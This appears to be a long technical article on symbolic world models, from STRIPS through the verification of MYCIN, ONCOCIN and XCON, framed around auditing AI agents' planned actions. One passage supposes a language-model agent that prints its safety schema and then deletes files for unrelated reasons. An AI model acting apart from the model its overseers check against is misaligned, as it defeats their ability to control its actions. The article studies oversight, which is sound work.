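# Hand-Built and Learned Symbolic World Models as a Basis for Auditing AI Planners

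## What a symbolic world model is and what an overseer needs from one

A symbolic world model is a description, in rules or code a person can read, of how actions change the world. It lists the conditions each action requires and the facts the action makes true or false. A planner is a program that searches this description for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, so it can work out the consequences of a step before anyone takes it. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute wrote an early and influential symbolic world model around 1970 for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. Over the next two decades, the builders of expert systems, programs that give specialist advice from a store of rules, wrote related models for medicine, tax planning and computer configuration. Most of AI then turned to neural networks, which learn from data and usually don't produce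 such a description.

Symbolic world models are an older idea with a new use now that agents can delete files or move money. A person or another program has to decide whether a planned action may go ahead, and that overseer needs an account of what the action will do.

### States, action schemas and the update rule

Much of the standard notation descends from STRIPS, Shakey's planning program. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) described a situation by a set of logical formulas, such as ATR(a) for "the robot is at a" and AT(B, b) for "box B is at b". ATR and AT are predicates, which are named properties or relations that are true or false of objects. In the simplified form that later became standard, a state is the set of such facts that are true, and anything outside the set counts as false. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026), like most of the planning literature, calls this convention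 the closed-world assumption.

An action schema is a template that becomes a particular action when specific objects replace its parameters. The 1971 paper's example is push(k, m, n), which moves object k from place m to place n. Its precondition is that the robot and the object are both at m. Its effects are a delete list, which contains those two facts, and an add list, which places the robot and the object at n.

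Write pre(a), add(a) and del(a) for the three sets of facts that belong to an action a. The action applies in a state s when every fact in pre(a) is in s. The next state is then

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

or, in words, the old state minus the deleted facts plus the added ones. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each applies in the state that the previous one leaves, and the last state satisfies the goal. Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability*, work the rule through for a robot hand that picks up block A: the facts clear(A), onTable(A) and handEmpty go, and holding(A) comes in.

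Everything that neither list mentions stays as it was. Earlier attempts to plan by pure logic had failed because they lacked this default and needed separate statements about everything an action leaves unchanged (the "frame problem"). In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) described the default as arguably their main technical contribution. They also called their treatment of it vague and flawed, and others took years to give it a precise meaning.

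Symbolic models are easier for people to read because they are compact. Fifty true-or-false facts allow more than a thousand trillion states, far too many to inspect in a table, but a handful of schemas covers them all. According to Planning.Wiki, PDDL has been a standard notation for writing such models since a planning competition in 1998.

### An agent that deletes files

Take a software agent that tidies a company's shared drive. Its model has two predicates, exists(f) and backed-up(f), and this schema for the riskiest thing it does:

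```
delete(f)
  preconditions:  exists(f), backed-up(f)
  deletes:        exists(f)
  adds:           nothing
```

Suppose the drive holds two files and the state is {exists(report), backed-up(report), exists(notes)}. The action delete(report) applies, since both its preconditions are in the set, and it leaves {backed-up(report), exists(notes)}. The action delete(notes) does not apply, because backed-up(notes) is absent and therefore false. Suppose the agent also has a second schema, back-up(f), which requires exists(f) and adds backed-up(f), and its goal is to get rid of notes. A planner will return a two-step plan, back-up(notes) and then delete(notes), which an overseer can check by hand.

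Under the closed-world assumption, the agent leaves the file alone if the record of its backup goes missing, which happens to be the safe error here. If the author had instead written a negative precondition, such as that f is *not* under legal hold, a missing record of a hold would have allowed the agent to delete the file.

### Rules that draw conclusions

The rules of an expert system look much like action schemas but serve a different purpose. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives the basic form of the rules in MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that advised doctors on antibiotics: if there is evidence for A and B, conclude that there is evidence for C. The rules and facts make up the knowledge base. A separate inference engine chains the rules together, either forward from the data or, as MYCIN mostly did, backward from a question to the data that would settle it.

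Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* cites a typical MYCIN rule, which is roughly that if the organism is a gram-negative, anaerobic rod, its genus may be bacteroides, with a weight of 0.6. Applying the rule adds to the program's conclusions about the patient's situation without changing that situation. The schema delete(f) describes a change from one situation to another, so it needs a list of facts to remove, which the MYCIN rule lacks.

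Still, the two are closely related. In their retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson wrote a STRIPS operator as an if-then rule whose "then" part retracts some facts and asserts others. They also pointed out that their method for finding relevant operators was essentially the one that backward-chaining rule interpreters used many years later. Both also count as hand-written models because people wrote down in symbols what they believed to be true, which can be wrong. As a student on the MYCIN project, Clancey labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later, he decided that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

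### Verification and validation

*Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) describes an expert system as both software and a model of human knowledge. The software can therefore pass every check while the model is wrong. For this reason, researchers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its stated specification, from validation, which checks whether it is right for the world and for its users' purpose. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010) added such checks to a planner for the Mars Express orbiter, and they use the same terms for planning models in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*.

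The file agent shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the specification is that no file is ever lost, meaning that in every state the agent can reach, each file that was on the drive at the start either still exists or has a backup. The property holds at the start because all the files exist. Only delete(f) removes exists(f), and it requires backed-up(f), which neither schema removes. So no step can break the property, however long the plan is.

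That proof is complete and covers every plan the model allows, but it establishes nothing about the actual drive. Suppose the backup service discards copies after thirty days. This is in effect a third action, expire(f), which makes backed-up(f) false, so the real system can reach a state in which a file has neither an original nor a copy. Finding this problem requires knowing about the backup service, because the two schemas don't include the expiry.

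Validation also has no natural end point. According to O'Keefe and O'Leary, a model is never absolutely valid, and it may be valid for one application but not for another. The same schema for thirty-day backups might be adequate for holiday photographs but unacceptable for court records.

### Dynamics inside a neural network

A neural network can also predict what an action will do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that a language model, trained only to predict the next piece of text, may pick up models of actions and their effects along the way. What changes is the overseer's access to them. An explicit model has a transition function that one can query directly, whereas an implicit one, in the terms of *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), has its predictive structure embedded in learned representations or policies and exposes no separate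 function to ask. (An explicit model in this sense need not be readable: a neural network that serves as a simulator answers queries too.)

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models nonetheless do something like the update rule internally. They gave three models stories in which someone puts objects into seven boxes, removes them and moves them between boxes. They then trained probes, small classifiers that try to read a fact off a network's internal activations. In CodeLlama-13B, at the last word before the answer, probes could tell whether an object was in the box the question was about with an accuracy near 0.9. Probes for where each mentioned object was, across all the boxes, stayed below 0.3. The model gathered the relevant information once the question came, rather than keeping a running state of the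 world.

The network handled removal with a shortcut that in effect tagged the object as removed, regardless of the box, and suppressed it everywhere. To test this, the researchers wrote stories in which the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0, then asked what Box 3 contains. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the hat in 84% of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. The update rule cannot make this mistake, because the hat is not in Box 0, so the precondition for removal fails and the state does not change.

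These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the larger one did far better on some tests. When a story removed an object and later put it in another box, the larger model failed 1% of the time and the smaller one 62%. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that even small models can outperform people at following objects through natural stories. So the case against relying on implicit models can't be that they predict badly.

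A result about chess supports this claim better. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small transformers on records of games, and those trained on the most data produced legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. The researchers then tested the networks against an opponent that chose whichever of its own legal moves was most likely to provoke an illegal reply. None of the 24 networks was sound, meaning that it produced only legal moves in every position. One of the most robust, trained on 16 million human games, made an illegal move in fewer than 40% of games that began with familiar openings, but in 86% of those that began with sixty random legal moves. Its average accuracy had almost completely hidden these failures. Failures in unusual positions matter to an overseer because an action worth stopping is likely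 to be unusual.

Researchers can sometimes extract a readable model from a neural network. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers on sequences of actions from five planning puzzles. They then queried the trained network after each step to find which facts held, and used the outputs to assemble preconditions and effects. Standard transformers mostly failed on sequences longer than those in their training. Yet the symbolic models extracted from those same networks, using short sequences, solved every test problem in four of the puzzles and 98% in the fifth. However, people must supply the list of facts to query, so the extracted model will omit any hazard missing from that list.

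### Four questions for an overseer

An overseer who relies on a world model to approve or stop an agent's actions needs to know whether a person can read the model and whether it describes the world accurately, including the facts that matter for safety. The overseer also needs to know whether the system actually acts on the model and whether people can keep it correct as the world changes.

Symbolic models have a large advantage in readability, though a smaller one than it may seem. MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. Any doctor can follow it, but as Clancey points out, the rule base doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A reader who doesn't know this is poorly placed to judge an exception. Size also makes models harder to read. Cesta and colleagues report that models for space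 missions are often too complex for even engineers and scientists to check by inspection. A readable name can also mislead, because whether backed-up(f) means "a copy exists" or "a copy job started" depends on the code that sets it.

Making the model true is harder, because nobody can list every condition a real action depends on. John McCarthy's example was a rowboat, which will cross the river only if the oars are present and unbroken, they fit the rowlocks, and countless other conditions hold. Fikes and Nilsson list further assumptions among the limits of STRIPS: actions happen one at a time, each is effectively instantaneous, and nothing changes except through the planned actions. The last assumption fails daily on a shared drive. If a colleague edits notes after the backup and before the deletion, the agent's state still contains backed-up(notes), and the deletion destroys the new edits.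 Omissions are worse. A model with no predicate for legal hold cannot forbid deleting evidence, and a year of successful tidying would not expose the gap.

Whether the system acts on the model was already an issue in 1971, when Fikes and Nilsson warned readers not to confuse an operator, which the planner applies to a description, with the routine that moves the robot. When Shakey carried out a plan, the outcome often differed from the prediction, so the team wrote an execution monitor. It worked out which facts had to hold after each step for the rest of the plan to succeed, and checked them. After the file agent's first step, those facts are exists(notes) and backed-up(notes). If the backup failed, the monitor would find that backed-up(notes) did not hold and repeat the step. But the monitor did not verify its sensor readings, so it would not catch a backup tool that wrongly reported success.

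The gap between a world model and what drives an agent's choices can be wider when the agent is learned. Balogh and Jelasity could decode a chess position from their networks, but in most of them that position played no causal role in the choice of move. A language model could print the schema for delete(f) and then issue a deletion command for reasons unrelated to it. The schema constrains the agent only if every deletion has to pass a check against it. Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to prove AI behaviour safe relative to a world model, calls for this kind of arrangement.

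Hand-written world models are criticised most for their upkeep. Kikaj and colleagues call building them by hand costly, error-prone and difficult to scale, and *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) describes the labour of adapting them as the trade-off for their transparency. For example, a new contract with the backup provider can make delete(f) unsafe even though its definition in the model hasn't changed. But once someone notices the problem, they have a specific line to correct. In current language-model agents, according to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), the pieces of a world model are usually scattered across prompts, network weights, databases, tools and controller code, which makes them hard to inspect and update.

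## MYCIN and ONCOCIN: expert panels and automatic rule checks

Stanford researchers tried two early ways of checking the hand-written knowledge in their medical expert systems. The MYCIN team mixed the program's advice with advice from people and asked outside doctors which recommendations they would accept. The team behind ONCOCIN, a later system for cancer treatment, wrote a program that searches the rules for contradictions and gaps. This check covers every situation the rules can describe, whereas a panel can recognise bad advice only in the cases it sees. However, the check can't establish whether the rules are true.

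### Why MYCIN's builders needed a panel

MYCIN often had to recommend antibiotics before the laboratory had identified the organism. The team counted its advice as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong. In *The Problem of Evaluation*, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) explain why they did not judge the advice by the eventual laboratory result or the patient's recovery. Suppose MYCIN recommends drugs against the four most likely bacteria and the culture then grows a fifth, so rare that no specialist expected it. The advice was still sound, given what anyone knew at the time. Recovery is a poor guide too, because some patients die despite the best treatment and others recover despite the wrong drug.

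Two early studies, both on infections of the blood, used this standard. In the first, reported in Shortliffe's 1974 dissertation, five Stanford specialists reviewed 15 cases and approved just under 75% of the advice. For the second, in the mid-1970s, the team sent the charts of 15 patients to ten evaluators, half of them from other centres. Some took more than a year to return the forms, and approval was again about 75%. The team had wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used the program on patients.

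Neither study could show whether 75% was a bad score, because nobody had rated human doctors on the same cases. The evaluators also knew they were judging a computer, and they seem to have held it to a different and perhaps stricter standard. One doubted that it had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

### The blinded study

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) dealt with both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods or its rules for meningitis picked ten past patients with the disease from a county hospital's records. The doctor chose difficult cases and made sure they included tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections.

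The researchers ran MYCIN, unmodified, on a written summary of each case. They gave the same summaries to five faculty specialists at Stanford, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. The tenth prescription was the treatment the hospital's doctors had given. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the management of meningitis, received the ten prescriptions for each case in random order and a uniform format. They did not know that one prescriber was a computer program. The researchers asked these evaluators to write down their own recommendation first, and then to class each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. With ten cases, ten prescriptions per case and eight evaluators, there were 800 ratings.

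| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, of 80 | Cases in which a majority of the panel (five or more of the eight) accepted, of 10 | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Mean of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
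| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

In the three cases where MYCIN did not win the panel's approval, it had recommended penicillin alone, and many of the evaluators wanted a different or additional drug. In one of these cases, four of the eight evaluators had prescribed penicillin alone themselves, and the other four rejected it. The hospital's doctors, like MYCIN, covered every treatable organism, but they used more drugs. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

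### What ten cases can support

The study is good evidence that MYCIN's advice on difficult meningitis cases was comparable to that of Stanford's specialists, but weak evidence that it was better. MYCIN led the highest-rated specialist by two ratings out of 80, and all eight evaluators rated each prescription, so a single case could move a score by ten percentage points. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but those ten included the student, whose prescriptions the panel accepted only 30% of the time.

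The evaluators also often disagreed with each other. Buchanan and Shortliffe report a 1979 reanalysis of the data by Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group. On average, two evaluators agreed 59% of the time on whether a prescription was acceptable. If they had accepted prescriptions at random, at the panel's overall rate of 53.5%, they would have agreed about half the time. In 37 of the 800 ratings, evaluators contradicted themselves, for example by rejecting a prescription identical to their own. Some of them may have been reacting to the doses, which they were supposed to ignore.

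Letsinger also scored each evaluator's own recommendations by the judgments of the other seven. The evaluators averaged 70%, and half of them scored higher than all ten prescribers, including MYCIN. They may have had an unfair advantage, since they could have looked at the ten prescriptions before writing their own. Still, the comparison makes it hard to treat MYCIN's first place as evidence that it was better than the leading specialists.

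The zero in MYCIN's last column matters more to an overseer than its rank, but ten cases provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if they had been a random sample, a program that missed a treatable organism in 26% of cases would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of no misses in ten. Yu and colleagues instead chose the cases for variety and difficulty, which makes the result more impressive but even harder to convert into a failure rate. They add that MYCIN had been run on several hundred other meningitis cases outside this blinded comparison.

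Preece's survey of the field in North America, *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, cites an estimate of about 900 paths through MYCIN's rules. Testing each path once would take about 900 cases, and someone would have to check the answer to each. A real consultation follows several paths, so these tests would still miss most combinations of paths.

The panel also judged the advice on paper. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of the project's book, the team planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and it retired the infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978. So the study could not show how doctors would use the advice or what would happen when they entered the wrong facts.

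### From faulty cases to faulty rules

*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program Randall Davis wrote to help correct MYCIN's rules. After running a case, if a doctor judged the diagnosis wrong, TEIRESIAS helped the doctor trace it to the faulty or missing rule and correct it. The program also kept a summary of which conditions the existing rules on each subject used. If those rules usually included the site of the infection, for example, and a new rule did not, TEIRESIAS suggested adding it.

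A rule added to fix one fault may interact with old rules and spoil advice that used to be good. Buchanan and Shortliffe recommend keeping a library of past cases and rerunning them all after every change, but this reveals a fault only if some case triggers it. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, point out that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee a fault-free knowledge base. They were building ONCOCIN and wanted to look for errors before the system could run any cases.

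ONCOCIN advised doctors at a Stanford clinic whose cancer patients were on experimental treatment protocols. A protocol specifies which drugs a patient receives, when to do laboratory tests and when to change the dose. Each ONCOCIN rule set one quantity, such as a dose, under stated conditions and in a stated context, such as one drug within a particular combination. The program tried default rules only if no ordinary rule succeeded. Unlike MYCIN's rules, ONCOCIN's carried no weights, and every condition had a definite value.

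The checker first sorts the rules into sets, each of which determines the same quantity in the same context. For each set, it collects all the conditions that any of the rules mention and makes a table with a row for every combination of their values. Beside each combination it enters the rules that would succeed and the value each would give. It then looks for four patterns:

- **Conflict:** two rules succeed in the same situation and give different values.
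- **Redundancy:** two rules succeed in the same situation and give the same value.
- **Subsumption:** two rules give the same value, but one has extra conditions, so whenever it succeeds the simpler rule does too.
- **Missing rule:** no rule succeeds for some combination.

The method requires definite values so that each patient falls into exactly one row. In a system like MYCIN, evidence can partly support several values at once, so the rows would overlap.

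### The cytoxan table

Suwa and colleagues demonstrate the checker on seven rules for dosing cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug, in the drug combination CVP. Someone had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether the changes had introduced errors. The rules depend on three conditions: whether the patient's blood counts are good enough to avoid a dose reduction, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle since significant radiation. Each condition has two possible values, so there are eight combinations.

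| | Blood counts good enough? | First chemotherapy cycle? | First cycle since radiation? | Rules that succeed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | yes | yes | 80, default 76 | no problem |
| C2 | no | yes | yes | 667, 67 | redundant |
| C3 | yes | yes | no | default 76 | no problem |
| C4 | no | yes | no | none | missing |
| C5 | yes | no | yes | 82, default 76 | no problem |
| C6 | no | no | yes | 600, 69 | conflict |
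| C7 | yes | no | no | default 76 | no problem |
| C8 | no | no | no | none | missing |

In C1, rule 80 gives a dose of 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface. Rule 76 would instead raise the previous dose by 50 milligrams per square metre. The two don't conflict, because rule 76 is a default and is not tried when rule 80 succeeds. In C2, rules 667 and 67 both start from 250 milligrams and reduce it to allow for the low blood counts, so one of them is unnecessary.

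The conflict in C6 arises for a patient with low blood counts in a later cycle, just after radiation. Rule 600 gives the previous dose or 250 milligrams per square metre, whichever is smaller. Rule 69 also reduces the dose for the low blood counts. Rule 600 makes no such reduction, so it would give this patient the same dose that rule 82 gives a patient with adequate counts, which is serious because the drug is toxic.

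The missing rules in C4 and C8 are a single gap, since both rows describe a patient who has low blood counts and has not just had radiation. The rows differ only in whether this is the first chemotherapy cycle. The default doesn't cover them because it too requires good counts. The checker drafts the missing rule for C4 in English and leaves the dose blank for an expert to fill in.

### Which findings are errors

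Suwa and colleagues regard conflict as the only one of the three kinds of inconsistency that is certain to be an error. Redundancy does no immediate harm in ONCOCIN, where the first successful rule sets the value, but it becomes a problem later if someone corrects one copy of a rule but not the other. In a system with weights, two redundant rules count the same evidence twice and make the conclusion look stronger than it is. Subsumption can be deliberate in such a system, because an expert may want the more specific rule to add a little weight.

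A missing rule may not be an error either. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, the version of the article in the MYCIN book, gives the examples of pregnant men and alcoholic infants. A table of all combinations includes them, so the checker would propose a rule for each. A person has to say that these cases don't occur. The designers planned to record such answers so that the checker would omit those rows in future.

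A conflict between rules matters only if the situation that triggers it can arise. In *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues consider one rule under which anything new and big is expensive and another under which anything broken and big is not. The rules conflict only for something new, big and broken. Their system would prompt the developer to say whether such a thing can exist, since that depends on facts about the world.

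In ONCOCIN, the checker found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicting and redundant rules, most of which were in the wrong table because they had the wrong context. It once proposed a rule for a meaningless combination, and when the team discussed why, they realised that several yes-or-no conditions were really different values of a single one. The specialists and programmers both found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules. Suwa and colleagues give no counts of the errors, so the share of faults the checker caught is unknown.

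### Following chains of rules

ONCOCIN's checker compared only rules that set the same quantity directly. Later tools followed conclusions through chains of rules. Lockheed developed CHECK and then EVA, researchers at AT&T and Boeing developed KB-Reducer, and Concordia University in Montreal developed COVER with Bell Canada. Preece sorts the faults they look for into four types of anomaly:

- **Redundancy:** removing a rule would change none of the final conclusions. If all professors have PhDs and everyone with a PhD is a graduate, a separate rule that professors are graduates adds nothing.
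- **Ambivalence:** a possible set of inputs leads to conclusions that experts have declared incompatible. Suppose that one rule makes every teaching assistant a member of staff and another makes every enrolled teaching assistant a student. The rules are ambivalent if nobody can be both.
- **Circularity:** the rules can go round in a loop, as when having a degree implies being a graduate and being a graduate implies having a degree.
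- **Deficiency:** a possible set of inputs leads to no conclusion where there should be one.

ONCOCIN's checker would have missed the problem with the teaching assistants, because "staff" and "student" are different conclusions and belong in different tables. EVA can catch it, but only after someone has declared "staff" and "student" incompatible.

KB-Reducer works out which inputs are enough to produce each conclusion. Preece illustrates this with four rules: *a* or *b* gives *p*; *c* gives *q*; *p* and *q* together give *r*; and if *r* has not been established, *d* gives not-*p*. A table of the rules about *p* would show a clash when *a* and *d* hold and *r* does not, but not whether this can happen, because *r* depends on other rules. KB-Reducer traces *r* back to the inputs and finds that it always needs *c*. So if *a* and *d* hold and *c* does not, the rules conclude both *p* and not-*p*.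 A person can then ask whether any real case has those inputs.

This can take a lot of computation. Each input may be present, explicitly absent or left unmentioned, so *n* inputs allow 3ⁿ combinations, or about 847 billion for 25 inputs. Real knowledge bases make far fewer distinctions. KB-Reducer checked one with 570 rules in ten hours of computing time and generated 35,000 combinations. Boeing's applications never came near the worst case, though the developers found that the tool needed a great deal of computation to run.

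The tools found real faults in systems already in use. Boeing ran KB-Reducer on seven of its systems and found various faults. COVER found faults in systems from Bell Canada, NASA, 3M and the British health services. The checks that needed the least computation, such as those for conditions that nothing could ever satisfy, found the largest share. Preece reports no totals, and warns that an anomaly is only a symptom that someone must investigate before calling it an error. Better evidence comes from an experiment by the contractor SAIC on two systems from the nuclear industry. People who used an anomaly-detection tool were significantly better at finding faults than a control group.

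### What developers did in practice

Few developers used these methods. In *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*, Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert surveyed 70 people, nearly all developers, about sixty expert-system projects, mostly in aerospace. Of these systems, 52% had no documented requirements, so verification in the strict sense was impossible because there was no specification to check them against. A tool such as COVER could still have searched them for contradictions, which doesn't require a specification.

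Developers mostly compared the output with expected results and asked an expert to look at the rules, which 59% of respondents reported doing. An expert's review is worth less when the same expert supplied the knowledge, and some of the experts had built the systems themselves. Structural testing, which means choosing test cases to exercise every part of the knowledge base, was reported by 44%. In interviews this testing proved to be weak, because many developers had never measured how many rules their tests covered, and they generally tested each rule as if it were independent of the others.

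Most respondents had expected their system to be at least as accurate as the expert, but 62% judged it less accurate. Even so, 96% of those with an opinion thought their system at least as reliable as conventional software. These are people's impressions of their own work, so they are better evidence of habits than of accuracy. They do show that being able to read and check the rules did not mean that anyone did so systematically.

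### Consistent rules can still be false

If someone mistyped the dose in rule 80 of the cytoxan table as 2,500 milligrams instead of 250, the table would keep the same eight rows and findings, and C1 would still show no problem. A doctor would probably notice the error at once, but the checker has nothing to compare the number with. Preece calls this a fundamental limitation of every anomaly checker, because they inspect the form of the rules and have no access to knowledge about the real world. The limitation also affects the search for gaps. To avoid proposing endless meaningless rules, COVER considers only combinations of facts that existing rules connect, so it may miss a rule that should link two facts if the rules' author never realised they were related.

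The Lockheed team hoped that EVA would also check whether the expert's knowledge was correct. Developers could declare limits, such as the lowest and highest possible age of a person, and EVA would flag any fact outside them. This would catch the mistyped dose if somebody had declared a maximum. But the maximum is also written by hand, and EVA can only compare it with the other statements, so it can miss a wrong dose if the expert's maximum is wrong too.

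An independent source of knowledge helps more. ScriptGen, a program for testing ONCOCIN, used its own knowledge base to generate plausible patient histories over many clinic visits. Preece explains that this kind of second model should come from different experts so that it doesn't repeat the first group's mistakes. Researchers planted ten errors in ONCOCIN of kinds a specialist thought likely, and ScriptGen's test cases exposed five. Redundant rules could keep the test cases from exposing an error, so Preece suggests running an anomaly checker first.

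The remaining option is for a person to read the rules. Clancey found that this could achieve little when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's knowledge base with a tutoring program called GUIDON. If a doctor asked why MYCIN was asking whether the patient's defences were weakened, it could already show the chain of rules that led from the question to the organism causing the infection. But Clancey explains that these answers covered only how the program was using a rule, not why the rule was right.

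One of Clancey's examples is a rule for patients with bacterial meningitis when there is only circumstantial evidence of the cause. If the patient takes corticosteroids, the rule suggests *E. coli* with a weight of 0.4 and two other bacteria. It doesn't give the reason, which is that steroids weaken the immune system and let bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. The weight is also hard to judge because, according to Clancey, such weights generally combine how likely a cause is with how important it is to consider when choosing treatment. A doctor who thinks 0.4 is too high can't tell whether whoever wrote the rule overestimated the frequency or was deliberately cautious.

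Other parts of the rules look like medical knowledge but serve a different purpose. Some rules apply only if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule writers assumed that children are not alcoholics, so they added the age condition to keep the program from asking whether a child is one. A reader could mistake the age condition for a finding about how the disease affects adults.

*Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that MYCIN's rules did not distinguish between definitions, causes, statistical correlations and chance associations. For example, all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods by definition, in any hospital, but a link between left-handedness and infection in one hospital's records may not hold elsewhere. The two would look alike as rules, and someone deciding whether to use MYCIN in another city would need to tell them apart.

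MYCIN's rules had a place for a justification, but the program could not reason with the text stored there. Clancey also found that doctors often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. There is also no obvious point at which to stop explaining. A full explanation of the tetracycline rule, for example, soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds. Replacing the rules with full causal chains would not have solved the problem either, because a doctor can't observe many of the steps and has to assume that they happened.

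Clancey proposed keeping the quick rules for diagnosis and storing the reasons for them separately, at a level that connects with what the reader already knows. He describes a program that did this for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For example, the explanation for a rule about alcoholism is that alcoholics may breathe in secretions from the mouth and throat, which carries organisms to the lungs, and that their defences are weaker. A doctor can dispute that explanation much more easily than a bare association between alcoholism and a bacterium.

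Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) no longer thought of a justification as objective proof that a rule was correct, since people can find reasons for or against almost any rule as circumstances change. He wanted the record to state what had been wrong with the previous version of the rule, given how people had used it. For a dose rule, the record might note which patients the old version had served badly, and a later reader could check that against the clinic's records.

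## XCON: keeping thousands of rules correct

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, had to keep the rules of its expert system R1, which became known as XCON, correct through years of daily use. MYCIN's builders did not have to do this because MYCIN never reached the hospital wards. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began writing R1 in December 1978, and from January 1980 DEC used it to work out how to assemble the computers its customers had ordered. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules. A person could read any one of them, but DEC found them harder and harder to change because each rule's effect depended on many others.

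### From an order to a buildable machine

DEC let customers choose from a long list of options, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. An order for a VAX-11/780, the first model R1 handled, typically included about 90 components. Some orders left out essential components or combined incompatible ones. Someone had to catch these errors, add what was missing, and draw the diagrams technicians used to place each part. DEC had tried several times to write a conventional program for the job and failed.

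*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes two stores of knowledge. The first was a database of the 420 components that DEC supported for the machine, with about eight properties for each. The entry for one disk controller, for example, gave the power it drew, the slots it needed and the number of drives it could support. The second was a set of rules, which had grown to 772 by April 1980. About 480 of them covered how to put components together, and the rest handled tasks such as counting parts and printing the results.

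R1 kept a description of the order and the half-finished design in a working memory. On each cycle it found every rule whose conditions matched this memory, picked one, and carried out its action, which usually added, changed or deleted items in the memory. R1's rules are therefore closer to STRIPS operators than MYCIN's are, although they change a design rather than a physical machine. McDermott divided the work into 84 subtasks, called contexts, with about eight rules each. A rule could fire only while its own context was active.

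R1 searched among alternatives only when it packed circuit boards into boxes. Otherwise, it used its rules to choose an acceptable next step each time and never undid one. This saved computation, but it left the knowledge of what makes a configuration correct scattered through the rules for building one. R1 had no separate test oracle (a procedure that automatically decides whether an output is correct), so people had to check its diagrams.

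### Fifty orders, and then the factories

The first prototype had about 250 rules and could configure only simple orders. McDermott had pressed DEC's experts for exceptions, and they had assured him that they had told him everything relevant. When they saw the program's output, they asked how it could have produced such a result. The conditions they had left out mostly seemed obvious once they explained them. By September 1979 R1 had about 750 rules, and the special cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

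In October and November, DEC gave R1 its 50 most recently booked orders. Six experts checked the output in batches of ten. In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott reports that the experts spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than human configurers normally worked out. After each batch, McDermott and a DEC engineer fixed the faults and reran the failed orders with the next ten. The experts concluded that R1 could take over from people.

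This was a weaker test than MYCIN's blinded study. The experts knew the configurations came from the program, and McDermott doesn't mention any human configurations of the same orders for comparison. The program also changed between batches, so the 50 orders tested several versions of it.

By April 1980 experts had examined R1's work on more than 300 further orders and rejected nine. But from May to December, as R1 spread to all of DEC's assembly plants in the United States, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. An engineer traced the reports to five about equally common causes: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in typing the order, and confusion by the person reporting. On those figures, R1's rules or data were at fault in roughly a quarter of orders, whereas DEC had expected it to get at least 90% right.

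McDermott explained that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. The Carnegie Mellon group had also rewritten the program in a newer version of its programming language in the first half of 1980, cutting the 750 rules to about 500. McDermott does not blame the rewrite, but the panel had approved the older rules.

One complaint was that R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders, which was a main reason for building it. In July 1980 a factory manager explained that this made the output useless for assembly, because the factory built what it could from the parts on the order and asked the customer about the rest. About a fifth of orders were incomplete. Experts had checked the diagrams to see whether the configurations were correct, but nobody had asked whether the factory could use them.

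### Growth, cost and value

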